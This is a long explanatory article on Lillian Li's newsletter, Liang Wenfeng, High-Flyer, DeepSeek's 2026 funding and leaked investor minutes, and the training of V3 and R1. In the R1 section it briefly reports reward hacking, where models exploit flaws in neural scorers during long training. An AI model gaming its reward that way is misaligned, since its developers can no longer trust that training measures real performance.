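# Lillian Li's Chinese Characteristics and the Story of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

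## What did Lillian Li write, and did she write about DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quant fund, which trades using mathematical models run on computers. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek. When ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduced him to English readers, High-Flyer ranked among China's top four quant funds and paid for everything DeepSeek did. High-Flyer is no longer its only funder. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a 2026 round of nearly $16 billion, with money from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions.

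Liang's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He was still pressing it on investors in May 2026, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The work needs a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. US export controls make compute harder to get in China by restricting Chinese companies' ability to buy or access advanced chips. DeepSeek is also known for open weights, meaning it releases its models' trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them, though it does not always release them immediately. Willison (2026), in *35 posts tagged "deepseek"*, found the latest V4 Pro model available only through an online interface and could not confirm that the weights would follow.

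Lillian Li is an investor who wrote *Chinese Characteristics*, a popular English newsletter on Chinese technology companies. No known text by her discusses DeepSeek. The last issue listed in Reletter's *Chinese Characteristics*, a newsletter directory entry, is dated 31 December 2022, almost five months before Liang told an interviewer that he had set up the company. She did develop a way of analysing Chinese technology companies, based on the generation before DeepSeek.

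### The newsletter

Li comes from Qingdao, on China's east coast, but spent most of her life in Europe. She studied economics at Cambridge and international development at the London School of Economics, then became a venture capital investor at Salesforce Ventures and Eight Roads Ventures. In London, she co-founded Diversity VC, a non-profit that promotes diversity in venture capital. She moved back to China in 2020 and wrote the first issue of the newsletter in a quarantine room.

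The newsletter ran to 96 issues, most of them long. Another directory entry, Newsletterly's *Chinese Characteristics*, reproduces her description of the project, in which she says that Chinese technology had become a "mirror world" to the Western one and that English readers were getting a distorted picture of it. The page sorts her earlier posts by type. Some are studies of Bilibili (video), Alibaba (online shopping), Ant Group (payments and finance) and Pinduoduo (discount shopping). Others explain trends such as livestreaming and community group buying, and one is about why China had no giant companies selling software to businesses. The categories do not include AI laboratories or hedge funds.

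### How she read Chinese companies

Li set out her method most fully in 2021, in an interview with James Chater for The Wire China. She complained that most English-language discussion of Chinese technology is really about the United States, and portrays China as either behind and copying everything or ahead and about to crush everyone. Having worked in Europe, which both countries tend to overlook, she felt no need to end every analysis with what it meant for America. Chinese technology, she said, is "only weird if you assume the U.S. is the default normal". She had in mind readers in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Colombia.

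This is harder to keep up than it sounds, and Li did not always manage it in the same conversation. She told Chater that China was "definitely ahead" in many parts of the consumer internet. When he asked what "ahead" meant, she partly took it back, saying that Chinese companies had started from different conditions and so had been able to reach a different place, which Western observers now chose to call "ahead".

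Bilibili was one of the first companies she tried this on. Li had watched a lot of YouTube in the West, and after her move she looked for the nearest Chinese equivalent. Bilibili has videos, but it also publishes essays and comics, sells anime merchandise, and earns money from mobile games, premium content and shopping as well as advertising. It looks cluttered as a copy of YouTube. Li assumed the clutter had a purpose and looked for a goal that would explain it. She decided that Bilibili aimed to be the default place where young people go for any kind of entertainment, so games and comics belonged there as much as videos.

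She generalised this into a contrast between Western apps, which mostly do one or two things well, and Chinese "super apps", which try to "own the user" by keeping a person inside one app for as long as possible. She argued that they do this by mixing usefulness with entertainment and social status. This is a persuasive account of product strategy, but the method is risky because an analyst who assumes that every odd feature has a good reason will usually find one, even for features that are mistakes.

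Chater asked Li how the big technology companies had changed life for China's citizens. Li replied that 1.4 billion people are too many for a single answer, and that she tends to divide the market by city tier, a ranking that puts Beijing and Shanghai in the first tier and smaller, generally poorer cities below. She called this "still a very crude way of doing it". She said the giants had remade shopping, payments, communication and entertainment in the first tier. People in lower-tier cities had felt much less of this over the previous five years, because most of the giants were pursuing affluent urban customers and passing over even the poorer residents of Beijing and Shanghai. The notable exceptions were Pinduoduo and the short-video company Kuaishou.

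A national average would hide these differences between tiers. They also suggest an opening for a challenger, because the underserved population is large and, by Li's account, switches platforms easily. She said Chinese consumers had learned to adapt fast and to try any new platform that offered large enough subsidies, which left the established companies permanently unsure of their customers' loyalty. Li expected the giants to stop neglecting the underserved customers.

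If starting conditions matter this much, countries with similar conditions should produce similar companies, and Li thought they had. She pointed to Sea and Grab in South East Asia and Rappi in South America, super apps from regions where, as in China, institutions were immature and private markets were hard for outsiders to understand. But by her own account those regions took inspiration from the Chinese giants, so imitation could explain the similarity about as well as shared conditions could.

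Her other main idea was that the largest platforms are institutions, because they do work a government would otherwise have to do. Her example was Didi, the ride-hailing company. Before Didi, Chinese cities had many unlicensed taxis that local authorities were supposed to regulate but did not. Didi replaced them with a centralised service. Li borrowed a term from the political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* describes how governments try to make societies "legible", or easy for officials to see and understand. Didi made the taxi trade legible by bringing what had been invisible to officials into one company's system.

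On this view, the Chinese state and the platforms need each other but also fight. Chater raised the $2.8 billion antitrust fine that Alibaba had just received, suggesting that it was large enough to be felt but too small to do real damage. Li agreed and cited the Chinese saying about killing the chicken to show the monkey, meaning that the fine warned other companies. Regulators could have taken 10 percent of Alibaba's global revenue but chose not to. On Sinica Podcast's *The parallel world of Chinese tech, with Lillian Li* (March 2021), she described the US and Chinese responses to platform power as starkly different. She told The Wire China that they differed because Chinese officials understood that these companies were doing institutional work, while the West had not yet recognized this.

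Li mentioned AI itself only in passing. Near the end of the interview, she noted that China's five-year plans had turned towards "deep tech" (hardware, semiconductors, cloud computing and AI), which she called new avenues of innovation. She also described a usual order of development, in which consumer companies such as Amazon come first, then business software companies such as Salesforce, then companies such as Twilio that make tools for software developers. DeepSeek does not fit this order well. It came out of a hedge fund, and ChinaTalk described it as concentrating on basic technology rather than commercial applications, so the idea of "owning the user" hardly applies to it either. Li had specified that her remarks about companies reaching a turning point applied to consumer technology.

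### The record on DeepSeek

Li stopped writing the newsletter full-time in the summer of 2022. In *The next chapter*, she told her readers that she would join the private companies team of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm, in mid-July. The post gives no year, but according to her Baillie Gifford staff profile, she joined in 2022 and leads the team's presence in China. She wrote that full-time writing was lonely, that she could not delegate any of it, and that she worried when things went well and more when they went badly. She also missed investing, and had toyed with starting her own fund before Chinese regulations put her off.

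Li planned to continue *Chinese Characteristics* after the move. She would close the paid tier and refund subscribers, then take a two-month break before resuming the free edition every two weeks with the same business analysis. She would no longer make predictions about specific companies or industries because of compliance laws, she said. She would also share no confidential information, and the opinions would be hers, not her employer's. So even if the newsletter had continued into the DeepSeek years, Li could have used it to explain the company's business but not to predict how it would do.

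Li did not keep to the fortnightly schedule. Reletter lists three more issues after *The next chapter*. The first is on the mental models of Chinese technology. The second, an imagined history of China in the 2020s, opens with an apology for announcing a comeback and then vanishing for a month. In the third, a review of 2022 written on New Year's Eve, Li promised to return the following week with her reflections on the year. Reletter lists no such issue, and Newsletterly now marks the newsletter inactive. The Org's *Lillian Li*, a profile on a site of company organisation charts, gives June 2022 as the newsletter's end date. Li published issues after that, so the date probably marks when writing stopped being her job.

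DeepSeek came after Li's review of 2022. High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023, and the following month, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said he had created a separate company for the work. The models that made DeepSeek famous, V3 and R1, came out in December 2024 and January 2025.

Li could still have written about DeepSeek or High-Flyer elsewhere. Her old premium posts are closed to new readers, and according to a notice on Newsletterly, emails asking for them will not be answered. Those posts predate DeepSeek, but one could mention High-Flyer, which was already an established fund. Li also had a following on Twitter, and there could be a post, a talk or a note to clients on the subject. The Org describes her as an investor in private and public markets with an emphasis on AI, so she has reason to follow DeepSeek.

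In February 2025 Li's employer, Baillie Gifford, published *DeepSeek* (2025), a short article that gives the firm's view and is not evidence of hers, though readers could easily mistake it for her opinion. It names no author and addresses investors in emerging markets, while Li had joined the private companies team. The article treats DeepSeek as a classic case of a cheap, good-enough product threatening expensive incumbents. It also describes China as stronger at adapting proven technologies for mass production than at original discovery, which is close to the framing Li had objected to in 2021. She may or may not agree with that framing today.

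## How did a hedge fund come to build DeepSeek, and what did Liang Wenfeng want?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an engineer who came to finance while looking for a use for machine learning. He grew up in the 1980s in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught primary school, and studied AI at Zhejiang University. 暗涌Waves, a Chinese business outlet that interviewed him in May 2023 and July 2024, reports that he then rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another until it worked in finance. He turned down a friend who was building flying machines and later founded the drone company DJI.

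### The fund and its chips

High-Flyer started in 2015, though Liang counts his own work in the field from about 2008. Most founders of leading Chinese quant funds had worked for American or European hedge funds, but High-Flyer's core team, including Liang, had no quant experience. By 2021 the fund had grown to about 100 billion yuan.

Liang explained the business in an August 2019 speech, which Geopolitechs has translated. He said the "portfolio manager" at a quant fund is really a cluster of servers. Until 2017 most Chinese quant funds relied on multi-factor models. Researchers looked for measurable features of a stock, called factors, that helped predict its price, and combined as many as they could find. By 2017 few new factors were left to find, and AI gradually replaced the older method.

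Liang estimated that the funds' technological capabilities doubled every 18 months, but their average performance barely improved because the market became more efficient at the same time. He expected the next gains to come from running several strategies on the same money at once. Each strategy needed its own team, so costs would rise faster than revenue. Four years before DeepSeek existed, quant funds were already competing through increasingly expensive research.

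High-Flyer had about 100 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019, the year it set up an AI company. High-Flyer's first large cluster, Fire-Flyer I, cost roughly 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. Two years later, the firm spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. In 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, according to a Caijing report cited by 暗涌Waves.

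Liang told 暗涌Waves that trading alone needed only a few cards and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. He wanted to know, for example, whether one concise framework could describe the whole financial market. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He had also concluded from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 that progress would take a great deal of compute. Trading was probably a bigger part of his motive than he acknowledged in this account, which he gave after ChatGPT had made the purchase look far-sighted. In his 2019 speech, he described clients calling as soon as High-Flyer's weekly results fell behind, in an industry where AI was displacing everything else.

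The fund seems to have shrunk after 2021. In its introduction to the second interview, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* valued High-Flyer at $8 billion. If that figure and the earlier 100 billion yuan both measure money under management, High-Flyer had shrunk by about two-fifths by late 2024. Liang said in 2023 that the fund no longer raised much money from the public.

High-Flyer nevertheless gave DeepSeek most of what a new AI laboratory needs: a research budget, a cluster that was already running, and engineers on loan until it could hire its own. Liang added that the fund gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of that. 暗涌Waves estimated at the time that starting work on large models cost 50 million yuan and each training run about 10 million, while its interviewer put the cost of competing seriously at $300 million.

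Liang looked for other backers in 2023. The venture capitalists he met wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes, which did not suit a company that put research first. According to a digest of Caixin's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025), Chinese venture and private equity investors generally preferred simple business models. Quant funds, which already employed mathematicians and ran large computers, unintentionally filled some of the funding gap. Ubiquant, another quant fund, also trained large models.

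Because High-Flyer funded it, DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to demand a product. In July 2024, 暗涌Waves counted seven large-model start-ups in China and found that only DeepSeek had given up on building applications alongside its models. DeepSeek had this freedom because Liang ran both the fund and the laboratory, and it would last only as long as the fund could cover DeepSeek's costs.

### What Liang said he wanted

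In the 2023 interview, Liang treated AGI as an almost obvious choice. Many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI before they succeeded in finance, and AGI was one of the hardest things left to try. He also wanted to test his conjecture that human thinking may essentially be a language process, in which case human-like intelligence could emerge from language models. When asked for a commercial reason, he said there probably wasn't one, because basic research brings so little return.

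A year later he talked much more about China. For 30 years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad and then made money from applications. He thought that as China grew richer, it should contribute to the technology too. Liang said that in AI "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years by which people often say China trails the United States, and that a country that only imitates will always be behind. He said Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. He credited Nvidia's lead to a whole Western community of researchers and firms that could see the next generation of technology coming, and said China lacked such a community.

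ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity, not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. But in the interview ChinaTalk was introducing, Liang repeatedly brings up China's place in the world.

Liang gave several reasons for releasing models openly. In 2023 he wanted even small applications to have cheap access, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. In 2024 he argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since competitors were catching up with OpenAI even though its models were closed. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team, which would keep its know-how after others had copied its results. Openness also helped with recruitment, because engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. These reasons are partly self-interested, which makes the policy easier to believe than generosity alone would. He said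 DeepSeek would not switch to closed models.

Liang said the ban on shipments of advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. He said the company had no plans to raise funds "in the short term", and argued that "more investments do not equal more innovation", because otherwise the big companies would already have done all the innovating.

### Hiring and research culture

Most of what is known about how DeepSeek works comes from Liang. He told 暗涌Waves in 2023 that High-Flyer filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He said an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while a beginner has to work it out and may find a method that better fits the present situation. He applied the same rule to sales, where one of the fund's two main salespeople had come from the trade in German machinery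 and the other had written software for a brokerage. The team behind V2, DeepSeek's model of May 2024, included nobody recruited back from overseas. He described its members as fresh graduates, doctoral students near the end of their courses, and people a few years into their careers.

Liang said that researchers chose their own projects, and that anyone could use the training cluster without approval or recruit interested colleagues. V2's new version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, began this way. A young researcher thought of it while reviewing how attention had evolved. Management did step in once an idea looked promising, and in this case it formed a team, which took months to get the new version working.

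The interviewer noticed that a row of meeting rooms had doors on both sides, which staff said was to allow for chance encounters. DeepSeek researchers and industry insiders, all unnamed, credited Liang with a "terrifying ability to learn" and said he was more geek than boss. According to the reporters, he spent his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like everyone else. The founder of another leading quant fund said High-Flyer had always gone its own way, even when that was controversial. The interviewer had also heard that DeepSeek moved chips and people around freely. These remarks are mostly about Liang's character, and no named employee confirms the open access to compute.

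### The fundraising

DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round in April 2026. Less than two years earlier, Liang had said he had no short-term plans to raise outside money. Because he had ruled it out only for the short term and had looked for funders in 2023, the change is smaller than it looks. But the sums are far larger than anything High-Flyer had spent.

The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion), according to 孔 (2026) in China Entrepreneur magazine's *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. Liang put in about 20 billion, making him the largest backer, which Jiang reported would keep him in control of the company's direction. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and companies linked to the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and a state AI investment fund also took part. In May, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026)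 had described a 70-billion-yuan round with the state-backed chip fund as a lead investor alongside Alibaba and Tencent.

DeepSeek has published little about any of this, but some of its investors had to disclose their involvement. At least three listed companies said they were taking part, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. A subsidiary of Korrun, one of these companies, put 40 million yuan into a fund that had raised 2.9 billion yuan. The fund passed all its money to a partnership, which invested in DeepSeek.

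DeepSeek was raising a second round of funding in July when comments attributed to Liang leaked and went viral. It told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, according to unnamed sources cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The pause was temporary, and by October DeepSeek had raised its target twice and taken in around $15 billion, according to *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026).

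Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in registration records that the new investors' partnership holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, which is now valued at about 615.5 billion yuan. That stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion that earlier reports gave for the second round. The amount raised is not in the filing, and DeepSeek has not disclosed it. Tencent and CATL affiliates were the largest contributors, followed by the state-owned operator China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities.

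The two rounds total more than 150 billion yuan, about 150 times the cost of Fire-Flyer II. DeepSeek is also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to media reports that 孔 cites. It plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, and it hired a former venture capital partner as chief financial officer in September. A listing is the usual way for investors to sell their stakes, and their need for such an exit was one of the things that put Liang off venture capital in 2023.

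### The leaked minutes

The comments that leaked in July came from an online meeting with investors in May, during the first round. 林 described the meeting as recent and placed it in the second round, but several accounts contradict that. The leaked document is dated 20 May, according to 虎嗅's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which published the full text.

虎嗅 also warned that names, numbers and wording in the text could be wrong, because software had transcribed the speech and AI had then arranged it without separating the speakers. 虎嗅 had not checked the text against a recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. DeepSeek still had not confirmed it three days later, when Feng (2026) wrote about it in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Sinocism published a bilingual version whose Chinese text credits a company called Guiji Zhineng with compiling and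 lightly editing the transcript.

The evidence that the minutes are authentic is stronger. 李 and 温 (2026) obtained the minutes for National Business Daily's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told them the content was genuine. Reports from before the leak also match the minutes. TMTPOST wrote on 22 May that Liang had told investors he would put open AGI research ahead of commercialisation. A June account by ChainCatcher describes a four-hour online meeting in mid-May, at which Liang spoke first and then took questions. The meeting certainly seems to have happened, and Liang's main message is well supported, but individual phrases and figures deserve less trust.

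Liang still named compute as the main gap between China and the United States, but since 2024 money had become part of the problem. He said that even if DeepSeek spent 50 billion yuan, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest ones. That would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a set of extracts, reports that he estimated DeepSeek's stock as equivalent to 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. In late 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel had guessed that it had more than 50,000. Liang had a reason to sound short of chips in front of investors, and the number may also be a transcription error, so the minutes do not establish how many chips DeepSeek had.

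According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quote is accurate, it is important because it sounds like an admission of getting around export controls. But a machine transcript can garble a short phrase like this.

Liang still said he was committed to openness. He told investors that DeepSeek would release even its strongest model, and that the public versions were identical to the ones it ran itself. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the online-only release of the latest V4 Pro, unless DeepSeek releases the weights later.

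Liang also explained why DeepSeek lost so little by letting others run its models. It set its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit, and he said no outside company could run the same model more cheaply. In 2024 he had described the margin as small, perhaps because he was then counting staff and research among the costs. He said he could have charged more in 2026 because doubling the price would hardly have reduced use.

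Liang's ambition in 2024 for China to originate rather than follow is harder to judge. In the minutes, he expected Chinese companies to be the world's largest producers of AI and to sell it more cheaply than anyone else, much as they do in other industries, but he still hoped for a breakthrough. His path to AGI now ran from today's agents, which carry out tasks for a user, to "continual learning", in which a model goes on learning after its training, and then to models that develop their own successors. In 2024 he had said that even DeepSeek's staff disagreed about the route. He had also named multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, as one of three main bets, but by 2026 it was no longer part of the main route. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

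Liang said that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time, that DeepSeek had no performance targets, and that people rarely worked overtime. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, contrasted this with "996", the practice of working from nine to nine, six days a week. Liang's reasons were that research needs slack and that a company that turns down most projects has less to do. In 2024 he had said DeepSeek had no departments, but he now expected more of them as the company grew, with stricter hierarchy in some.

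The one interest he would not give up was keeping the team together. He said the new funding had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that first-round investors also had to promise not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start competitors. This fits with Liang's description of the team in 2024 as DeepSeek's main protection against competitors. He also said then that many of his staff cared more about research than money, but by 2026 he was evidently not relying on that to keep them.

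Liang called products a by-product of AGI research and said DeepSeek was still far from turning fully to business. He compared last year's consumer market and this year's business market to sesame seeds, and said the watermelon was further on. To reassure investors, he suggested that DeepSeek might not be far from a profit if it earned several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and that it could live on selling access to its models if the technology stopped improving. The Information later reported revenue of about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, for the first seven months of the year. That was roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025, but to reach even $200 million for the year, DeepSeek would have to earn almost twice as much in the last five months as in the first seven.

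## What was new in V3 and R1, and what did they cost?

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Few of the ideas in V3 were new. DeepSeek had already used the main ones in V2, and its achievement was making them work together at a much larger scale on a modest number of chips. R1 was more of a surprise, because DeepSeek published a detailed method for training a model to reason. OpenAI had built a reasoning model first but kept its method secret.

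### How V3 saves compute

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about one in eighteen, for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

It does this with a mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each one suits the current token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how the router activates the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. One further expert processes every token and learns general patterns, so the others don't all have to learn them.

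V3's router chooses experts afresh for every token in every layer, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) oversimplifies when it describes the experts as specialised models, one for maths, one for coding and so on. But the paper is right that V3's architecture had precedents. Google used mixtures of experts for translation in 2020, and Mistral used one in its Mixtral model about a year before V3.

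DeepSeek's own contribution was to use more, smaller experts. Older designs sent each token to one or two large experts. DeepSeek splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. This allows many more combinations of experts with the same amount of computation. With 16 experts and two active, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 allows more than 4.4 billion combinations.

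A router can send most tokens to the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. The usual fix is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied instead on an adjustment to each expert's selection score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. The adjustment affects only which experts the router selects, not how much their output counts.

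*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), which Liang co-wrote, reports that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 2,448 billion, and Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B took 394 billion, although Qwen has only about a ninth of V3's parameters. V3's design reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in case the next token uses them.

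V3 also needs less memory for attention. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has already processed, so longer texts need more memory. V3 compresses a token's keys and values into one much shorter vector. It stores only this vector and a small one recording the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values when needed. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 was trained to handle, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

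DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. The links between H800s are slower than those between the standard chips. This is a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. V3's chips needed roughly as much time for communication as for computation. DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once, and it limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

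The other big saving came from doing most of V3's multiplication with less precise 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so scaling the numbers to fit one unusually large value can round its neighbours to almost nothing. DeepSeek therefore scaled them in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 lost accuracy when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. Attention and the router stayed at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

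### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek calculated its famous cost figure by multiplying the hours of chip time used in training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the hours for each training stage.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
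| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Spread over 2,048 chips, the main training comes to about 54 days.

The number of hours is believable. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations per token, or about 3.7 trillion trillion operations in total. To finish in the reported hours, each chip must have averaged about 386 trillion operations a second. That is roughly two-fifths of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic and a fifth of its 8-bit speed, which is good but not extraordinary. This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

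DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, because it is based only on chip hours and an assumed rent. That rent covers a share of the cost of buying and powering the chips, but only for the hours of this one run, whereas a company that owns a cluster pays for it up front. High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer II cluster alone had cost more than 20 times the figure for V3.

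DeepSeek used the outputs of an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training can hardly include training that model, since the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, took 101,000 hours.

$5.576 million is roughly what it would cost to train V3 once on rented chips, for someone who already had the training method and the data. DeepSeek spent more to develop the model, though it has not said how much.

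### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers usually taught this by showing a model many worked solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team skipped that stage for R1-Zero. They gave V3's base model problems and rewarded it for correct results.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then scored every answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it checked whether the final result matched the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for keeping the working separate from the result. The training software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

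advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the model writes four answers and only one is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. With one correct answer in 16, that answer's advantage would be about +3.87, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the mean and there is nothing to reinforce, so the useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

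The method also restrains each update by capping the effect of large changes in an answer's probability and penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization. The standard method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Using the group's mean instead removes the need for that model. When Guo and colleagues carefully tuned the standard method on mathematics problems, it performed nearly as well as theirs, so the benefit is mainly lower cost and less tuning.

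DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules because a neural network used for scoring has flaws, and a model learns to exploit them over long training, a problem known as reward hacking. But rules work only where a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The model developed this reasoning only partly by itself, though Guo and colleagues presented it as the model's own development. The base model had already trained on a great deal of mathematical working from the web, including some answers from OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this gave it plausible solutions for the training to select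 from. They also attributed a late jump in accuracy to their decision to double the maximum answer length.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which people and V3 had adapted from R1-Zero's outputs. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model again on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning added general requests, with neural reward models scoring helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

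Much of this work went into making R1 pleasant to use. The readable examples cut accuracy on AIME to 59.0 percent, and the later stages brought it back to 79.8, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how much people would like the answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6.

Guo and colleagues compared their models with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. All figures in the table are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which measures skill in competitive programming.

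| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |

In early 2025, R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and behind it in science. Its 0.6-point lead on AIME means very little, because the test has 30 problems and the lead is less than a fifth of one. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Some test questions may have reached the training data in paraphrase, which DeepSeek's filters could not catch. But R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on a Chinese olympiad held after V3's training data ended, so memorised answers cannot explain all the results. R1 scored only 78.8 percent on the same olympiad.

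The extra training for R1-Zero and R1, including creating their data, took 147,000 chip hours and cost only $294,000 at the same assumed rent. That brings the total with V3 to about $5.9 million. This total again excludes preparatory work, including experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

DeepSeek also used R1's training data for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned six small Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples and released the fine-tuned models alongside R1. Anyone could download R1, but the download did not include the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. In DeepSeek's safety tests, 25.2 percent of R1's responses were unsafe without the filter and 8.5 percent with it, compared with 9.0 percent for o1.

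### V4 and DeepSeek's current standing

DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 through 2025 and then replaced them with V4. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 in April in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 3 percent, for each token, compared with 5.5 percent for V3. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept a million tokens of text, about eight times as much as V3.

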